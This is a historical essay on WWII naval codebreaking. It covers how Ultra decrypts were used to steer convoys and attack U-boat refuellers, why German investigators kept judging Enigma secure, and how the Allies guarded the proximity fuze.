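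Rohwer traces the voyage of convoy SC 48 across the Atlantic in October 1941. On 6 October Dönitz ordered several U-boats to head for a point southeast of Greenland. Bletchley Park read the message on the night of the 8th. The Admiralty saw that the point lay on the convoy's route and recommended a course farther south. On the 10th Dönitz assigned the U-boats attack areas. Bletchley Park read this order on the 12th, and the convoy turned southeast. By the 14th the trackers knew exactly where the U-boats would be, and the convoy was passing close to the southern end of their line. Early the next morning it met U-553, which was on its way to a position Dönitz had ordered only a few hours before. U-553 called in others, and over two days they sank nine ships. They also torpedoed the destroyer USS *Kearny*, killing the first Americans to die in the battle.

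Evasion had also failed in June, when convoy HX 133 lost six of its 49 ships in a six-day battle that Syrett describes in *The Battle for Convoy HX 133, 23-29 June 1941*. But Deutsch counts only one attack among about fifty North Atlantic convoys in the two months when the British were reading the cipher with little delay.

By Hinsley's figures, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month from March to June 1941 and 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year. Over six months, the lower rate meant nearly a million fewer tons sunk. Hinsley also cites an estimate, usually credited to Rohwer, that evasion saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. That estimate is higher because it allows for the extra U-boats at sea. Their average number in the Atlantic doubled from 18 in April to 36 in August, according to the US Navy study *Start of Wolf Packs*.

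Hinsley credits this victory entirely to Ultra, but other things changed too. Bray's history also credits the escorts and aircraft that began to operate from Iceland. Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hitler also wanted to avoid incidents with the Americans, who occupied Iceland in July. According to *Battle of Atlantic, July 1941, Indigo*, another extract from Blair, Dönitz therefore shifted most of that month's boats to southerly waters. Ultra was probably the largest cause, since escorts could defend a convoy but do little to stop U-boats from finding it. Still, the estimate of 350 ships credits evasion with some of the effect of these other changes.

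### The blackout of 1942

From February to December 1942 the Allies could not read Shark, the new cipher of the Atlantic U-boats. This gap was a partial natural experiment on the decrypts' value, because the Allies kept most of their other intelligence. They could still take bearings on U-boat radio signals and read the older naval cipher, in which German escort vessels reported U-boats leaving port.

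The first half of the year provides little evidence because most of the U-boats had gone to the American coast, where they hunted ships sailing alone and needed few radio orders. In June they sank about 626,000 tons of shipping with only 60 to 65 boats. The British had learned of this campaign in advance from decrypts and had warned Washington, but the US Navy had no tracking centre to act on the warning and had not yet organised coastal convoys.

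The second half is more useful because the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. Rohwer calculated how many of the North Atlantic convoys they found.

| Period | Allied reading of the U-boat cipher | Convoys that U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Little or no delay | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often no delay | 20% |

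On average 24 U-boats were on these routes in the second half of 1942, only a few more than a year earlier, so the number of U-boats does not explain the rise from 18% to 34%. By then German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953), a secret US Navy study, counts July to December 1942 as a period when the Germans could read Allied messages but the Allies could not read German ones. The rise therefore reflects both the Allies' loss of access to German messages and the Germans' new access to Allied ones.

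The improvement in January 1943 seems stronger evidence because 40 U-boats were then hunting, but the Germans had also lost the convoy cipher within days of the Allies' breaking Shark. The Naval Historical Society of Australia records that new British precautions shut the German codebreakers out from 15 December until February. The decrypts clearly helped, but neither change shows by how much.

In February 1943 each side was reading the other's messages, and German decrypts helped the U-boats find convoy ON 166. On the 18th the Germans decrypted its position, and Dönitz ordered a long patrol line across both its possible routes. Bletchley Park read that order on the 19th, and the convoy turned south. The Germans decrypted its new position the same day, and Dönitz added four boats to the southeast. Bletchley Park read this order on the 20th, but U-604 had found the convoy before it could turn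 again. The Germans sank 15 ships in six days and lost two U-boats.

Steering convoys away from U-boats left evidence of Allied codebreaking for an enemy who could read the convoys' orders. According to Knowles, the Germans became suspicious when convoys changed course just after a new patrol line had formed. The Germans also carelessly exposed their own codebreaking by referring to its results in a signal to U-boats. Bletchley Park read the signal, and the Allies replaced the convoy cipher in June 1943.

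Evasion could also fail because the people carrying it out did not know the reason for their orders. The US Navy told none of its operational commands about Ultra. Early in 1943 the Americans routed TM 1, a convoy of tankers from Trinidad, south of the Azores to avoid U-boats. The escort commander needed calmer water for refuelling, so he went north of the islands instead and met a wolf pack. Knowles recalled that only two of the tankers reached port.

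### The *Bismarck*'s supply ships

The British had tried using naval decrypts to mount attacks almost as soon as they could read German naval signals. In May 1941 Germany sent a group of ships into the Atlantic to support a raid by the battleship *Bismarck*. The group included five tankers and supply ships and two scouts, according to *The Atlantic Operation of the Bismarck-Prinz Eugen Battlegroup*. The British sank the *Bismarck* on 27 May with little help from Enigma. Her supply ships were still at sea, and the British learned their positions from signals to U-boats.

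The Admiralty wanted to destroy these ships but feared that if Germany lost them all at once, it would suspect that its cipher had been broken. By the usual account, the Admiralty ordered attacks on most of them and left two alone, the tanker *Gedania* and the scout *Gonzenheim*. British warships then met those two by chance in early June, and Germany lost them too. The British captains could have let the two ships go only if someone had told them why, which would have spread the secret through the fleet.

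An imaginary example shows what the Admiralty hoped to gain. Suppose eight ships are at sea and ordinary patrols have a one in three chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least six is about one in 50, which a worried staff might accept as very bad luck, but the chance of finding all eight is only about one in 6,600.

Beesly counts seven tankers and supply ships sunk, and Deutsch writes that the whole surface supply organisation was gone within weeks. The U-boat Archive holds a British report on the questioning of survivors from seven ships, including the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*. According to the newspaper report *Bismarck's Supply Vessels*, the Admiralty said publicly on 6 June only that its forces had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler. German investigators looked into the losses but continued to trust Enigma.

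### Attacks on refuelling meetings

Germany apparently stopped refuelling U-boats from surface ships in the Atlantic early in 1942 and turned to submarine tankers, which it had begun to build before the *Bismarck* sailed. A standard U-boat could spend 16 to 20 days on patrol in mid-Atlantic, or 32 to 36 if it refuelled there. Dönitz arranged the refuelling meetings by radio, far from land-based aircraft and usually away from convoy routes, and ordered radio silence around them. By early 1943 he had nine of these tankers, and there is no evidence that he had lost one at a meeting.

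The Allies knew the times and places of many meetings that winter but apparently attacked none of them. *Growth, Significance and Decline of the U-boat Refueling Fleet*, a chapter of the US Navy's history, attributes this mainly to a shortage of ships and aircraft, nearly all of which had to protect convoys. Fear of compromising the source was probably secondary. By June the U-boats had withdrawn from the main convoy routes, and the US Navy could send groups built around small escort carriers to hunt them.

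Luck played a large part in the first success. On 8 June aircraft from the carrier USS *Bogue* damaged a U-boat that had come upon a convoy, and Dönitz sent two refuellers to help it. The Americans decrypted that order on 11 June and also took bearings on the signals that followed. The carrier's group went looking for a patrol line and instead found the refueller U-118 at its meeting point, whose location the Americans had not decrypted. *Bogue*'s aircraft sank U-118 on 12 June.

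Decrypts played a larger part in the loss of U-117. On 1 August the Americans read an order for it to wait within 100 miles of a point west of the Azores. They read two more orders the same day, naming a closer position and the U-boat that U-117 was to supply from 3 August. The two boats missed each other, and the Americans did not read the message arranging a new meeting until a week after that meeting took place. But the area was small enough to search, and aircraft from USS *Card* sank U-117 on 7 August while it was refuelling the other boat.

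Decrypts that came too late for evasion could still lead to attacks. Evasion usually required a decrypt less than 48 hours old because the patrol lines kept moving, but Dönitz announced some U-boat meetings as much as two weeks ahead. The attacks from June to August 1943 succeeded even though, according to Bray's history, the US Navy read a day's U-boat messages within two days on only four occasions in those months.

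The Germans had lost three refuellers in the thirteen months before June 1943. They lost ten in the next seven months and ended the year with two. Some of these losses came from attacks on meetings, but land-based aircraft caught several refuellers on their way to or from port. Carrier groups sank seven of the thirteen refuellers lost in the twelve months from June 1943, land-based aircraft sank four and surface ships sank two. The carrier groups also sank ordinary U-boats. They made 44 attacks in mid-Atlantic in the summer of 1943, sinking 15 boats and damaging nine.

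Losing a refueller also ended the patrols of U-boats that were still afloat. *US Anti-Submarine CVE Task Groups and The Critical Refueling Rendezvous*, the next chapter of the navy's history, describes how Dönitz repeatedly ordered fighting boats to give their fuel to others and return. One captain replied, "We do not feel like returning", and asked to change places with another boat. Dönitz told him there was no other solution. Of 24 U-boats in distant waters at the beginning of August, only three remained to continue their patrols at the end of the month.

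### The Anglo-American dispute

The Admiralty objected to these attacks because the Germans had arranged the meetings by radio, in places an enemy had little other reason to search. If several meetings went wrong, the Germans might suspect their cipher and change it. The convoys would then lose their warning of U-boats, and Britain could not carry on the war without the convoys. Knowles later acknowledged that the British had "so much more to lose".

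Knowles gave two main reasons for attacking. Sinking a refueller disrupted the operations of every U-boat that depended on it. The Germans were also developing U-boats that could outrun most escorts under water, and a radio that could send a message in about ten seconds, which would have defeated direction finding and left codebreakers with much less to intercept. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the Americans expected the source to have low persistence, which is a reason to use it early. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, called his approach "the calculated risk".

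Both positions were reasonable given what each side stood to lose. The Americans would get much of the credit for a sunk U-boat, while Britain would suffer most if the convoys lost their warning. Armies that relied on decrypts from other Enigma keys might also suffer if the Germans stopped trusting the machine. The same problem had led the British to deny field commanders control of Ultra. In the Atlantic, however, the British could only advise, because King commanded the carriers.

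The Americans' main cover was direction finding. They had 30 to 35 listening stations around the Atlantic, and Knowles's office passed off positions from decrypts as fixes from these stations. Only three people in the office handled Ultra. Knowles said that the navy never attacked without a supporting fix or sighting.

This cover was weaker than it looked. Only 15 to 20% of the fixes fell in the best class, "within 50 miles", and the stations could not locate a U-boat that kept radio silence. When the Americans attacked a refueller and several other boats in the western South Atlantic, their only cover was a questionable aircraft sighting and a partial fix. Knowles recalled that they sank the refueller and two of the others. Rodger Winn, the head of the Admiralty's tracking room, sent him the comment "Too true to be good".

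The commander of a U-boat that escaped questioned whether German communications were secure. His superiors trusted the cipher and took no action. In response to the summer's losses, Dönitz's staff told fighting boats in September to give refuellers more protection against air attack, and in October ordered boats to approach submerged and refuel mainly at night. These orders would have helped against radar and air patrols, but not against an enemy who had read the time and place of the meeting. The staff assumed at first that the carriers were there only to protect convoys, so a carrier near a meeting point did not seem to need another explanation.

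The Allies fell three weeks behind in reading the cipher in July 1943, but Beesly does not connect this with the attacks. From mid-September until the end of the war, the US Navy read every day's U-boat traffic. The Admiralty may still have been right about the risk, because the source survived largely because the Germans blamed radar and other detection devices, which the Americans could not control. But the Americans had better reasons for attacking in June than in the winter. Few U-boats were left on the main convoy routes, so fewer ships would have been sunk if the Allies had temporarily lost the cipher, and the navy finally had carriers to spare.

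### How much the decrypts decided

The U-boats had lost the main battle before the carriers attacked their refuelling meetings. The table combines the Operations Evaluation Group's figures for the North Atlantic convoy battles of 1943 with Bray's record of how quickly the US Navy read the U-boats' messages.

| Month | Ships sunk | U-boats sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat lost | Days of traffic read within two days |
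|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 | 3.6 | 18 |
| March | 48 | 6 | 8.0 | 8 |
| April | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 12 |
| May | 19 | 34 | 0.56 | 9 |

The Americans read the traffic about as slowly in March, when convoys suffered heavy losses, as in May, when the U-boats suffered a disaster, so poor intelligence alone probably does not explain the March losses. By May the Allies had more escorts, aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean, and a short-wave radar that was much better at finding surfaced submarines. In these four months the Allies sank 60 U-boats: 30 with land-based aircraft, 27 with surface ships and three with carrier aircraft. Decrypts helped the Allies send these forces to the convoys in most danger, and convoys with enough protection to defeat the U-boats did not need to avoid them.

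Rohwer nevertheless ranked Ultra first among the causes of the victory in the spring of 1943, and thought that without it the turning point would have come months later. Beesly agreed that the Allies would have won anyway, but later and with greater losses. Their case is strongest for the period before April 1943. Steering convoys away from U-boats saved ships while the Allies were still building the escorts and aircraft they needed, and even Hinsley describes Ultra as only one of several causes of the success that followed. Ultra remained useful for attacking U-boats, however. Bray's history estimates that of the 489 U-boats the Allies sank at sea from January 1943, US forces sank about 63 with direct help from Ultra and 30 more with indirect help.

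A more sceptical argument rests on how few ships the U-boats sank in convoy. The Naval Historical Society of Australia sets Hinsley's claims against Blair's finding that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, or about 0.6%. The low figure weakens the idea that codebreakers alone saved Britain. But it includes the convoys that the Admiralty had steered around U-boats, so it cannot show how many ships would have sunk without the decrypts. In the first twenty days of March 1943, when evasion was failing, four eastbound convoys lost 40 of their 202 ships.

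## Why German investigators cleared Enigma

Between 1941 and 1943 the German navy investigated at least four times whether the Allies were reading Enigma. Each time the investigators concluded that the Allies were not reading it, or at most had captured some keys and could read messages for a short while. Meanwhile, the British and Americans were using decrypts to sink supply ships, steer convoys and attack refuelling meetings, and these operations left plenty of evidence.

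### Two inquiries in 1941

The first inquiry followed the loss of the *Bismarck*'s supply ships in June 1941, and the naval staff continued to trust the cipher afterwards. Captured keys would have been the right explanation at that point. According to Deutsch, Bletchley Park relied that summer on lists of settings that the British had seized in May from the weather ship *München* and from U-110. The lists would run out in August, so the codebreakers rushed to improve the bombe before then. They cut the time needed to find a setting to days, while the Germans assumed an enemy would need years. The historian Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that Bletchley Park read the navy's home waters key from 1 August 1941 until the end of the war.

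In late September the British submarine HMS *Clyde*, acting on a decrypt, surprised U-boats meeting in Tarafal Bay in the Cape Verde Islands. The U-boats escaped, but a British submarine had little reason to be in such a remote place unless the British knew about the meeting. Admiral Dönitz asked Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, the chief of naval communications, to investigate. Timothy Mulligan published an article on this review in 1985, and a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies gives the review's conclusion as "no problems".

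Dönitz still had doubts, so the navy added a fourth rotor to the Atlantic U-boats' Enigma machines the following February, which harmed the Allies more than either inquiry did.

### The warnings of 1943

By 1943 the navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Allied estimates of U-boat positions. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, a report intercepted on 18 April placed twenty U-boats in one rectangle of the North Atlantic, where a group of eighteen was waiting. Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate again. Maertens replied that the Allied reports cited direction finding as their source, and Dönitz's war diary attributed most of the Allies' knowledge to airborne radar.

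German investigators sensibly checked what the Allies knew by reading Allied messages. The check failed because the Americans presented positions learned from decrypts as direction-finding fixes, which also misled the Germans reading the messages.

That summer the navy reviewed its refuelling and other meetings at sea. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the NSA, the review found that Allied forces had turned up at every meeting between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from the period before. The investigators considered that the Allies might have broken Enigma but treated the idea as only "tentative".

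A message from German military intelligence in Switzerland arrived on 10 August. It reported that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The source was a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. Meyer writes that German intelligence considered this agent its best in Washington, but *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014) leaves open whether the person was a German agent at all or had simply talked to the Swiss.

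The naval security department answered that the Allies could not be reading Enigma continuously. It conceded that they might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, so it ordered a change of settings under the keyword "Andromeda", which addressed the wrong danger. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, says that little action followed the warning.

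A keyword change altered the settings in the printed key list. Each ship carried another keyword in a sealed envelope. In an example from a British wartime history, the word was DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so clerks added four to the number of each rotor, counting from 8 back round to 1, and rotors 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1. Other letters of the word shifted the ring settings and the plugboard connections. An enemy who had captured the list had to try 8 possible shifts of the rotors and 26 of the plugboard, or 208 combinations, which was only a minor obstacle. The list was unnecessary to an enemy who could work out each day's settings from the messages.

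The German navy later conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but held that they could have done so only by obtaining all the cipher material and the keyword. In March 1944 the Allies sank a submarine and the supply ship *Brake* at a meeting in the Indian Ocean, with little effort to hide the source of their intelligence. The navy responded by introducing separate Enigma settings for individual U-boats. This was a much better precaution, and it caused the Allies difficulty when U-boats adopted it widely late that year.

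### The argument from numbers

German investigators cleared Enigma because they believed it had too many possible settings for an enemy to search. They reasoned that an enemy could therefore read messages only with captured or stolen keys, which soon expired. So if the Allies seemed to know where the U-boats were for months on end, the investigators concluded that the Allies must have another source.

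The arithmetic behind the first step was correct. The three-rotor naval machine allowed 336 choices and orders of rotors and about 140 million million plugboard connections, for a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Testing them all at a thousand a second would have taken about 1.5 million years. But the bombe used a crib to deduce the plugboard connections, which left only 336 rotor orders with 17,576 positions each. That made about 5.9 million settings, few enough for a set of machines to test. The subtitle of *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (Ratcliff, 2003) describes the mistake as neglecting "the practical mathematics of cipher machines".

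German habits supplied the cribs. Ratcliff explains that the services coordinated poorly, so they sometimes had to send the same message word for word in several keys. Once Bletchley Park had read it in one key, it had a crib for the others. Weather reports helped in the same way. A calculation that assumed random text and perfect operators could not reveal this weakness.

The third step, that captured keys expire, was true, but the argument still failed because the second step depended on the first. Together the steps also made it almost impossible to find the machine at fault, because investigators could blame captured keys for any brief enemy success and conclude that lasting success had nothing to do with the cipher.

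German cryptographers could have found the flaw, and eventually one did. In 1944 the navy assigned a young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that an attacker could find the four-rotor machine's settings from a crib. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* gives the length of the crib he needed as 25 letters, while Meyer gives 50. Frowein received a decoration and the navy ordered changes to the rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

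### What the army had learned from Poland

The German army had known since 1939 that somebody had broken Enigma without a continuing supply of captured keys. After conquering Poland, it found deciphered German messages among Polish papers and learned that the codebreakers were young mathematics students, two of whom had received unusually large salaries.

The investigators re-examined Enigma and found the weakness the Poles had exploited. They concluded that enciphering each message's starting position twice could, in special cases, give away the key. But exploiting this would have required either a special machine, which the Poles had in fact built, or a long run on punched-card equipment, and the investigators doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. The army tightened the procedure in 1940, increased the plugboard connections from six pairs to ten, and considered the matter closed.

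German investigators reopened the question of Enigma's security in 1943. Two captured Polish officers confirmed that their bureau had read Enigma for several years before the war, but they had been too senior to know how. The interrogator did not press them for details. His colleagues decided that the Poles had exploited careless use of the machine and that the danger was past. The investigators had also heard from a prisoner in North Africa about a joint British and American "park" of punched-card machines, apparently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed up the report.

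Very little of this reached the people judging the naval cipher. An army officer named Kempe kept the Polish documents from Wilhelm Fenner, the armed forces' chief codebreaker, because of bad feeling between them. Meyer thinks the army probably never told the navy about the Polish decrypts. The armed forces' codebreakers did not hear about the August 1943 warning because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted secret information to those who needed it. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, count six separate cipher organisations with little cooperation between them. They reject lack of talent as an explanation, since some of Germany's best mathematicians worked in them.

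The army's specialists became much more suspicious than the navy's. *The War Diary of Inspectorate 7/VI* (2017) describes a department the army created in 1941 to examine the security of German ciphers. In earlier studies, the Germans had assumed that an attacker would need about 30 messages enciphered with identical settings. By 1944 army analysts thought that four would be enough, given sufficient machinery, and they called the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate".

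### Radar, spies and the Metox receiver

Investigators who believed the cipher was safe needed another explanation for the losses. *Search for Security*, Ratcliff's study of several surviving naval investigations, finds that they usually blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior radar and location equipment. These explanations were reasonable. Airborne radar did find many U-boats on the surface, and direction finding worked so well by July 1944 that, according to a Japanese attaché's report of German views, any transmission longer than ten seconds was certain to reveal the sender's position.

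Radar and air patrols also explain some of the successes later credited to decrypts. *WWII Myths* (2012) quotes the naval historian Clay Blair, who called it a myth that the Allies had wiped out the U-boat tankers in the summer of 1943 by acting on Enigma decrypts. A German officer who blamed aircraft for those losses was therefore often right about how the boat had been found, even if he wrongly believed that Enigma was secure.

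Betrayal was also plausible, since Hans-Thilo Schmidt had sold Enigma keys to the French before the war. In March 1944 the German army calculated that a treacherous clerk could reveal a day's settings by choosing five message keys in an agreed way, and that even careful checks would not catch him. As the Germans worried more about traitors, they put more effort into guarding and changing keys.

The most tempting explanation was the Metox receiver, which U-boats carried to detect radar from approaching aircraft but which also gave off weak radio waves. In August 1943 the navy became convinced that aircraft were homing in on these emissions. The chief of naval communications issued orders about Metox on 17, 21 and 26 August, within about two weeks of the warning from Switzerland. By 1 September the naval staff thought the emissions had very probably played a fatal part in the collapse of the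 U-boat campaign since May.

The Metox receiver did produce emissions, but there is no good evidence that they caused the losses. A more serious problem was that Metox could not detect the Allies' new short-wave radar. The theory that the emissions were to blame still had great appeal at the time, because it explained a sudden change, could be demonstrated on a test bench and had an easy remedy, which was to switch the receiver off.

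Neither Metox nor radar explained why Allied forces kept appearing at meeting points. Better detection would have increased losses wherever aircraft flew, whereas a broken cipher would have increased them most at places named in messages. The navy could have tested the cipher by ordering a false meeting in an empty part of the ocean and watching for Allied forces. Meyer records no such test. In November U-boat Command was still telling its captains that aircraft had found their patrol lines with "location methods which in part we have not yet been able to pick up".

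### How much suspicion the incidents justified

Suppose an investigator initially sees a 1% chance that the enemy is reading the cipher. Four meetings at sea then go wrong, and each failure is three times as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher as if he is not. The odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with each failure. After four failures they are 81 to 99, a probability of about 45%.

Now suppose that an aircraft flies over before each attack, or that the investigator has a high opinion of the enemy's radar. Each failure might then be only 1.2 times as likely if the enemy is reading the cipher as if they are not. Four such failures multiply the odds that the cipher is being read by about 2.1, raising the probability to just 2%.

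| Suspicion at the start | Each incident multiplies the odds by | Suspicion after four incidents | Incidents needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 45% | 5 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 2% | 26 |
| One in a million | 3 | 0.008% | 13 |
| One in a million | 1.2 | 0.0002% | 76 |

The lower half of the table shows that if the argument from numbers convinces an investigator that breaking the cipher is practically impossible, he needs many more incidents to change his mind, even if the enemy has no cover at all.

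Investigating incidents one at a time can also keep suspicion low. If a failure is three times as likely when Enigma is broken as when it is secure, one failure raises the suspicion from 1% to only about 3%. An investigator who dismisses that and starts the next inquiry at 1% again can go on clearing Enigma for years. Maertens's two inquiries, eighteen months apart, seem to have gone much like this. The review of meetings in August 1943 was better because it looked at a whole series together.

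Multiplying the odds in this way may overstate the evidence, because the incidents may share an innocent cause. If a new radar set explained the first failure, it would probably explain the other three, and four failures would then count for little more than one. But radar could not explain a message from Switzerland. If such a report was ten times as likely to arrive if it was true as if it was false, it would raise a suspicion of 2% to about 17%, and one of 45% to almost 90%. Even 17% would have justified an urgent test.

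### The Allies were slow too

German codebreakers read Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, Americans and Canadians used for Atlantic convoys, from early 1942, and the Allies did not replace it until 10 June 1943. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, shows that the Allies had many of the same difficulties as the Germans.

For most of 1942 the Allies could not read Shark, so they did not know what Dönitz was telling his captains about convoys. The Americans' suspicions grew stronger in February 1943, when U-boat patrol lines moved to follow the diversions of convoy ON 166. OP-20-G's Atlantic Section reported its fears to Admiral King's headquarters on 26 February. More clues came in March, but the section could not compare the German messages with the Allied ones. It had received none of the Allied dispatches behind the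 three cases from February to April that British investigators later confirmed.

Proof came in May with convoy HX 237. A message to U-boats gave the convoy's position as 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west. When the section finally gained access to the convoy files, it found that an escort had reported 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west, less than two miles away. The positions differed because the Germans had given the centre of a square on their naval grid. The British had reached the same conclusion independently, and the Allies introduced a new cipher within weeks. OP-20-G counted 22 confirmed or presumed cases of compromise in May and the first ten days of June.

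In September the Americans began to suspect that the Germans were reading the replacement, Naval Cypher No. 5. The British were not convinced, since the Germans could have pieced together a general picture of the convoys from low-grade sources. Maertens had given the same kind of explanation for Allied knowledge of the U-boats. The British explanation was plausible, but in October another matching position showed that the Germans had read at least one message in the new cipher.

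The main difference was that the Allies had better evidence. The Germans used Enigma to send U-boats convoy positions taken from decrypted Allied messages, and disguised them so little that the Allies could identify the messages they came from. German rules forbade this. The Naval Historical Society of Australia quotes a warning on B-Dienst reports that commands could pass on the contents only in urgent cases and in altered form. OP-20-G thought it might never have proved that the Germans were reading Allied messages if the German navy had followed its rules more carefully.

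The Allies sent Ultra to field commands in ciphers reserved for it and disguised it elsewhere, so the B-Dienst apparently never found a comparable match in Allied signals. In 1970 its former head, Heinz Bonatz, still took this as proof that Enigma had been secure. He argued that if the Allies had been reading Enigma, their own signals would have shown it, and he thought they would have boasted about it after the war.

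### Luck, cover and self-interest

Allied cover worked best in the first half of 1943, when it misled the Germans even through the Allied messages they deciphered. But it cannot explain why investigators cleared Enigma in August. By then the German navy had noticed the pattern of attacks on U-boat meetings, and an apparently well-placed source had reported that the Allies were reading Enigma, but the security department still ruled this out.

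Self-interest probably had more to do with the decision to clear Enigma. The naval communications service both ran the navy's ciphers and judged whether they were safe. In August 1943 it also set up a radar section to counter the Allied devices it blamed for the losses. If it had found Enigma insecure, it would have had to admit a failure that went back years and replace equipment throughout the fleet in wartime. Ratcliff describes a "stubborn belief" in the machine and blames the organisation of German intelligence more than any technical flaw.

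Meyer gives the Germans more credit, arguing that from 1943 they behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma traffic. They multiplied the number of keys, moved orders to couriers and telephone lines, and told some users not to send secret material by Enigma. Some of the most secret messages went by cipher teleprinter instead, but the British were reading that traffic too. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Germans increasingly distrusted the keys and the people who handled them but still trusted the principle of the machine.

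Self-interest or arrogance peculiar to the Germans cannot fully explain why they cleared Enigma, because the Allies also took more than a year to accept that their own convoy cipher was insecure. Luck also helped keep Ultra secret at several points. The Germans arrested Gustave Bertrand, who knew about the Polish work on Enigma, but he did not disclose it. They apparently caught some of the Polish codebreakers on their way to Spain and imprisoned them without finding out who they were.

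The Allies were also lucky that the Germans left several improvements to Enigma unfinished, any one of which, according to Meyer, could have ended the codebreaking. One was a rotor with adjustable notches, which made the movement of the other rotors much harder to predict. It was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, and the factory had nearly finished them when the war ended.

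## Weapons the enemy could copy: the proximity fuze and Window

German investigators had only indirect evidence that Enigma was being read, such as ambushed U-boats and sunken supply ships, and they wrongly concluded that it was not. A secret weapon can give an enemy much better evidence. Each proximity-fuzed shell that failed to explode was a sample of the device, containing a radio set that no cover story could explain.

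Even a fairly reliable weapon leaves samples for the enemy if gunners fire enough of it. Suppose they fire 10,000 shells over enemy-held land and 5% are duds, leaving 500 unexploded shells. If 99% of these break up or bury themselves on landing, five remain intact on the surface. If enemy search parties have a one-in-five chance of finding each one, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

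The real failure rate was higher than 5%. The Naval Historical Center reports that 70 to 80% of new fuzes worked overall, although some of the failures were shells that burst too early and left only fragments. The designers gave anti-aircraft fuzes a mechanism to explode shells that had missed. According to *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history from the laboratory that developed the fuze, this protected friendly units farther along the line of fire and kept duds from the enemy. It could not completely remove the risk of the enemy recovering a dud, and howitzer shells were meant to land among enemy troops.

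### The ban on use over land

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American forces, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a dud or a live round. Howeth notes that the ban confined the fuze to naval warfare and stopped warships from using it to bombard enemy-held coasts.

The US Army Air Forces pressed hardest for the ban. Allen writes in a popular history of the fuze that their commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, and other senior officers expected the enemy to obtain the fuze and use it against Allied aircraft. According to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*, some air generals had advised against developing it at all because they also feared that the enemy would learn to jam it. In *Scientists Against Time*, Baxter (1968) describes the worst case, in which German gunners with copied fuzes might "blast the 8th Air Force and the R.A.F. from their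 skies".

The air commanders had a strong argument, because an anti-aircraft weapon is worth more to the side with more enemy bombers to shoot at. Between March and July 1943, RAF Bomber Command flew 18,506 sorties in its campaign against the Ruhr and lost 4.7% of them, or about 870 aircraft. If guns caused a third of those losses and a copied fuze had made them three times as effective, the total would have risen to about 1,450 aircraft, or 7.8%. A crew's chance of surviving a tour of 30 operations would have fallen from 24% to 9%. Germany no longer had a bomber force on that scale for Allied gunners to shoot at.

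The argument was weakest on how long Germany would have needed to copy the fuze, because a good design did not guarantee mass production. Merle Tuve, the physicist who led the work, reported in 1944 on five companies that had made tubes tough enough for the fuze. One never got beyond laboratory production, another never made more than 4,000 a day, and a third could not exceed 20,000 a day. A fourth made two million tubes of poor quality before production stopped. Only the fifth, which made 260,000 a day, could supply the programme. German industry would have faced the same difficulty while Allied bombers were attacking its factories. A German device for jamming the fuze would have been a more immediate danger.

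The Allies first used the proximity fuze in the Pacific, where duds sank and the enemy could not recover them. They also expected Japan to be less able than Germany to detect the fuze's radio signals and find a countermeasure, and listening stations on land were less likely to pick up signals from the ocean. They deliberately waited about six months before introducing the fuze in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, which also gave them time to correct faults found in the Pacific.

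Ships in the Mediterranean often fought close to shore. Allen records that in 1943 a dud from a ship landed on Sicily, and headquarters sent a special patrol to recover the fuze. According to Naval Gazing's *The Proximity Fuze Part 2* (2020), British and American ships also used the fuze to defend the beachheads at Salerno and Anzio. In practice, commanders accepted some risk of losing a fuze to the enemy when the need was great enough.

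The Allies guarded the fuze on their own side too. Marines escorted trains that carried it, and when a transport ship reached port, nobody could go ashore until officers had accounted for every fuze on board. Few subcontractors knew what they were helping to make. The name VT, for "variable time", suggested an ordinary time fuze rather than one that used radio.

### What the fuze did at sea

In 1943 American ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed shells from their 5-inch guns. The proximity-fuzed shells were a quarter of the total but were credited with 51% of the hits on aircraft, so each was about three times as effective as a time-fuzed shell.

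Naval Gazing gives similar figures for that year, with 155 rounds per aircraft for the new fuze and 508 for the old one. In 1944 the figure for proximity-fuzed rounds rose to 421, even though the fuze had improved, mainly because ships had plenty of ammunition and opened fire earlier, at longer range. The number of rounds per aircraft therefore depends on the gunners' tactics as well as the fuze.

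Estimates of the fuze's advantage over time fuzes by the end of the war vary more widely. Invention & Technology puts it at six to one, and a member of the development team likewise thought the fuze had destroyed 278 aircraft where time fuzes would have destroyed 46. Naval Gazing reports claims of up to ten to one but says the higher figures probably came from technical performance data, not combat. A threefold gain is the best supported estimate because it rests on reports from ships in action.

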